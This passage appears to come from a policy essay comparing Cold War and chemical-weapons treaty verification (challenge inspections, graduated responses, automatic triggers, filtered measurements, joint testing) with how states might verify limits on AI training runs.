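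The commission could not fill gaps in an agreement. The two sides had never defined a "heavy" missile, so when the United States objected to the size of the Soviet SS-19, the commission left the question to the negotiators of the next treaty. The commission also depended on political support. Everard writes in *Arms Control Discourse* that the first Reagan administration played down its role and that public allegations of cheating made useful talks harder. During the Krasnoyarsk dispute, Soviet representatives conceded to the commission that the radar would be poor at tracking satellites, according to Podvig and Woolf, but getting the radar dismantled required political leaders.

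Later commissions had the same weakness. The INF Treaty's met only twice about the Russian missile before the United States decided to leave. Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024), in *Governing dual-use technologies*, note that when the United States formally accused Russia of violating New START in January 2023, that treaty's commission had not met since October 2021. (The AI incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed on in 2026 is for warnings about a country's own systems, so it is no substitute for such a body.)

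### Inspection on demand

Any member of the Chemical Weapons Convention can demand a "challenge inspection" of any site, declared or undeclared, in another member state. Trapp (2019), in *Compliance Management Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, explains that blocking one requires a three-quarters majority of the OPCW's Executive Council. The council has 41 members, so 31 must vote against the inspection within 12 hours to stop it.

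*The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Tucker, 2002) describes how an accusation is investigated. The suspect state learns the location at least 12 hours before the inspectors reach the country, and has up to 108 hours after their arrival to let them into the site. While they wait, the inspectors can search lorries leaving the site but not private cars. Once inside, they have 84 hours to inspect it. The state may also negotiate "managed access" to protect unrelated secrets. In a fictional case from Tucker's workshop, inspectors could enter only 5 of a laboratory's 15 rooms, chosen at random. If one room had held forbidden work, they would have had a two-in-three chance of missing it.

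No state has ever demanded a challenge inspection. The United States repeatedly accused Iran of violating the convention without asking for one. Tucker attributes such restraint to political considerations, the need to protect intelligence sources, and fear that the accused would demand an inspection in return. An accuser also risks inspectors finding nothing, which would make a true charge look false.

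Before the United States bombed Syria over the Douma attack in 2018, it could have demanded inspections of the sites it suspected. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (a 2020 article) quotes the arms control expert Paul Walker asking why it did not. An inspection might have produced evidence that other governments would accept. But it would also have given Syria several days to empty the buildings, and would not have punished anyone for the attack.

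Inspections also cost money. According to *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (Deutsch, 2026), the OPCW was short a quarter of its €83 million annual budget in November 2026, mainly because the United States had not paid its share.

### Showing the evidence

The safest evidence to publish is evidence that others can check without secret intelligence. The United States could make a strong case about the Krasnoyarsk radar from its position and the direction it faced. The two governments agreed on those facts and argued about what they meant. Podvig and Woolf contrast this case with the 9M729 dispute, in which the two sides never agreed on the facts.

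If the proof is secret, the accuser can still identify the object and the alleged violation while withholding the measurements. Naming the 9M729 missile forced Russia to give a more specific answer without revealing how American sensors had tracked it. The accuser can also brief allies in confidence, which won NATO's support over the missile but could not persuade Russia or the public.

An accuser can also give its intelligence to inspectors as a lead. In a challenge inspection, an observer from the accusing state can brief the team in confidence. The inspectors then gather their own documents and samples, and their report need not mention the original source. This worked in Iraq, where inspectors followed American tips and found no banned stockpiles, although the United States did not accept the result. The accuser has to trust the inspectors with its intelligence, and a suspected state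 that sees where they go first may guess who informed on it.

The same approach might have helped in the dispute over Moonshot. Experts trusted by both governments could have examined Anthropic's account records without publishing them. The experts might have established who was querying Claude, but they would have needed Moonshot's own records to learn what the company used to train Kimi K3.

### How much proof is enough

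Even with better instruments, governments must still decide how much proof to require. The political scientist Nancy Gallagher argues, in a history that Daley summarises, that "adequate" verification is a political settlement. Scientists can estimate how often a sensor will miss a violation or raise a false alarm, but politicians must decide how much of that risk to accept. Opponents of an agreement can exploit the uncertainty that remains.

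Her example is the debate over whether a state could evade a complete ban on nuclear tests by muffling explosions in a large cavity, as American officials accuse China of doing. Opponents of the ban assumed that the geology would be favourable and the concealment would succeed, and said that any chance of cheating was too much. Supporters stressed how hard it would be to dig the cavity, contain the explosion and hide the other signs. Both sides relied on real science, but they could not settle which risk to accept by science alone.

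A limit on AI training would raise the same argument. Suppose monitoring catches 90% of hidden training runs. An opponent can say that one run in ten would escape. A supporter can reply that a country attempting three runs would have a 99.9% chance of being caught at least once, if each run's chance of detection is independent of the others. The supporter has the better argument if cheating gives an advantage only after several runs, and the opponent does if a single run could be decisive. Daley expects some objections to expose real defects and others to be "killer amendments", demands that look technical but are meant to defeat the agreement.

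One proposal is for the parties to test objections under conditions they agreed on beforehand, disclose who funds each study, have other researchers repeat it, and publish the range of uncertainty. A panel with access to secret information could review evasion methods too dangerous to publish. These steps would make it harder to revive an old objection without new evidence, but only if both governments trusted the panel.

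Somebody must also apply the standard. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, inspectors establish the facts and the Executive Council judges compliance. Trapp finds the treaty vague about how far individual states may judge compliance themselves, and some of its negotiators insisted that this judgement belonged to the states.

### Responding in steps

A graduated response starts with a small, reversible step and becomes harsher only as the evidence improves or the violation continues. This suits cases where the evidence is unreliable, because the first step can include collecting better evidence.

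With the hypothetical monitoring system used earlier, one alarm raises the probability of cheating from 10% to 64%. A government that left the agreement at that point would be wrong more than a third of the time. If it instead ordered a second, independent check of the same quality, another alarm would raise the probability to 97%, and a clean result would lower it to 27%. Withdrawal usually ends the inspections that could provide this second check.

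The Standing Consultative Commission handled an admitted violation in 1976. Early that year, the Soviet Union was late in dismantling 41 old missile launchers that it was replacing with missiles on submarines. The Soviet Union accepted an American demand that no more of the replacement submarines begin sea trials until the dismantling was finished, and it met the new deadline of 1 June. The penalty kept the Soviet Union from benefiting from the delay and ended when it complied.

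The OPCW has a longer series of steps. At the end of 1999, almost a third of its members' initial declarations were overdue. The organisation generally avoided calling such failures non-compliance and sent staff to help. For more serious cases, its members can set a deadline, suspend a state's rights, recommend collective measures or refer the matter to the United Nations. They suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021 and restored them in 2026.

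A response should also let the accused correct a violation without being humiliated. For example, the Soviet Union could quietly stop using its air-defence radar in the suspicious way. According to Podvig and Woolf, the Obama administration's diplomacy over the 9M729 missile apparently depended on Russia first admitting a violation, which its leaders were not prepared to do.

But gradual pressure gives a determined cheater time. Russia deployed its missile while the United States pursued diplomacy, and Assad's government still had its hidden rockets when it fell, more than three years after the suspension began. AI may leave even less time. The forbidden training run described earlier could take only 29 days on 100,000 chips, so the first step would have to come within days. Daley suggests closer inspection or suspending access to each other's markets. A temporary halt to the suspect run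 would probably be more useful at first, since it would stop any violation while inspectors checked and would only delay an innocent developer.

### Inspections that nobody has to request

States avoid challenge inspections partly because one of them has to make the accusation. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, propose removing the need for an accuser. A permanent international body would monitor electricity use, chip exports and patterns of cloud computing. An anomaly in the computing data would automatically trigger an inspection, even if no government wanted to offend the suspect's powerful protector.

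An automatic trigger could have helped in Syria, which Russia protected. OPCW experts found gaps in Syria's declaration for years, and a rule could have given inspectors the right to search undeclared sites if any gap lasted more than a few months. Assad's government might still have refused entry, but that would have been a clear violation. An automatic trigger would have done little about the 9M729 missile, because each of its test flights looked lawful by itself.

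Automatic inspections also make false alarms less damaging. The 200 honest data centres in the earlier example would produce 24 false alarms a year. If each led to a routine visit, the inspectors would be busy, but no government would have accused another. The visits would still expose commercial and military secrets, and somebody would have to decide how large an anomaly should trigger a visit. Andersson Sundén and colleagues leave that question to later work.

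Two other findings from Wan and colleagues suggest practical difficulties. In their data on 33 treaties, inspectors came from the parties in 95% of the arrangements under two-party agreements, so a deal between only the United States and China would lack the neutral body that the design needs if it followed this pattern. They also estimate that international inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. They think that AI agreements could adopt reporting rules and triggers fairly easily but would struggle to get deep access to models and training data. Without that access, nobody could resolve the alarms that the triggers raised.

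### Consequences agreed in advance

Daley wants the parties to define a significant breach and its consequences before either side accuses the other. The Arms Control Association (2021) similarly urged members of the Chemical Weapons Convention to specify which rights a violator would lose.

Such a list would have helped Reagan's advisers in 1988, when they argued over whether to call the Krasnoyarsk radar a material breach without having decided what they would do next. It would not have saved the INF Treaty, because Russia denied the facts and the United States had other reasons to leave. A rigid list might do harm. Washington and Moscow settled the problem of Russia's RS-24 missile with a red box because they were free to overlook a probable violation. A compulsory penalty could have prevented that settlement.

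### Showing compliance and little else

Daley proposes letting an inspected state check what information leaves its buildings. This is part of a requirement he calls "filterability", under which monitoring equipment should report whether the state is complying and as little else as possible.

Chemical inspectors already use a simple version of this. Their portable analysers run "blinding" software that hides part of the results to protect commercial secrets. At the strictest of its five settings, the software reports only whether a sample contains a chemical from the treaty's list of the most dangerous substances. Tucker's workshop found that this seriously weakened the analysis. The chemist cannot tell whether a match is exact or even whether the machine is working, and the software does not report chemical weapons that are missing from the treaty's lists. An AI monitor that gave only a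 yes or no could likewise miss a new method of training.

A filtered measurement might have helped with the 9M729. A device could have shown whether the missile's tank held enough fuel to fly 500 km without revealing the rest of the design. Russia would probably have refused, but it would have had more trouble citing secrecy as the reason. Filtering would not have helped Iraq, which already had inspectors in its buildings but lacked the records to prove it had destroyed its weapons.

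Daley cites recent research that measured and reduced information leaks in six narrow verification tasks. This research is still far from producing a system that could withstand a hostile government, and no filter can limit what that government learns from its own spies and satellites.

### Testing the methods together

Daley cites the Group of Scientific Experts as a precedent for joint tests of monitoring equipment. The group spent two decades developing and testing ideas that later went into the monitoring system of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. Its work shows that scientists can start building a shared technical basis long before governments agree on a treaty.

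Joint tests would have helped most with the dispute over Soviet test yields, which the Joint Verification Experiment eventually eased. They would not have helped in the 2026 incident with the Chinese ship, when American forces acted on a chatbot's misreading of American intelligence. Even the test-ban monitoring network could not determine what caused the small tremors near Lop Nur in 2020.

AI negotiators could not take twenty years, as the seismic experts did. Seismic waves travel through rock the same way they did when the experts began, but Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that AI capabilities change in cycles of 6 to 24 months. Twenty years would cover 10 to 40 such cycles, so a method tested at the start might be useless by the end. The experts also worked within existing arms control institutions, which AI lacks.

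Daley therefore proposes short rounds of testing that researchers can revise as the technology changes. Each country could begin with its own exercises, or scientists could hold unofficial ones, with chip makers, cloud companies and AI laboratories taking part. The exercises would measure what each method detects, what secrets it leaks and how quickly it gives a warning.
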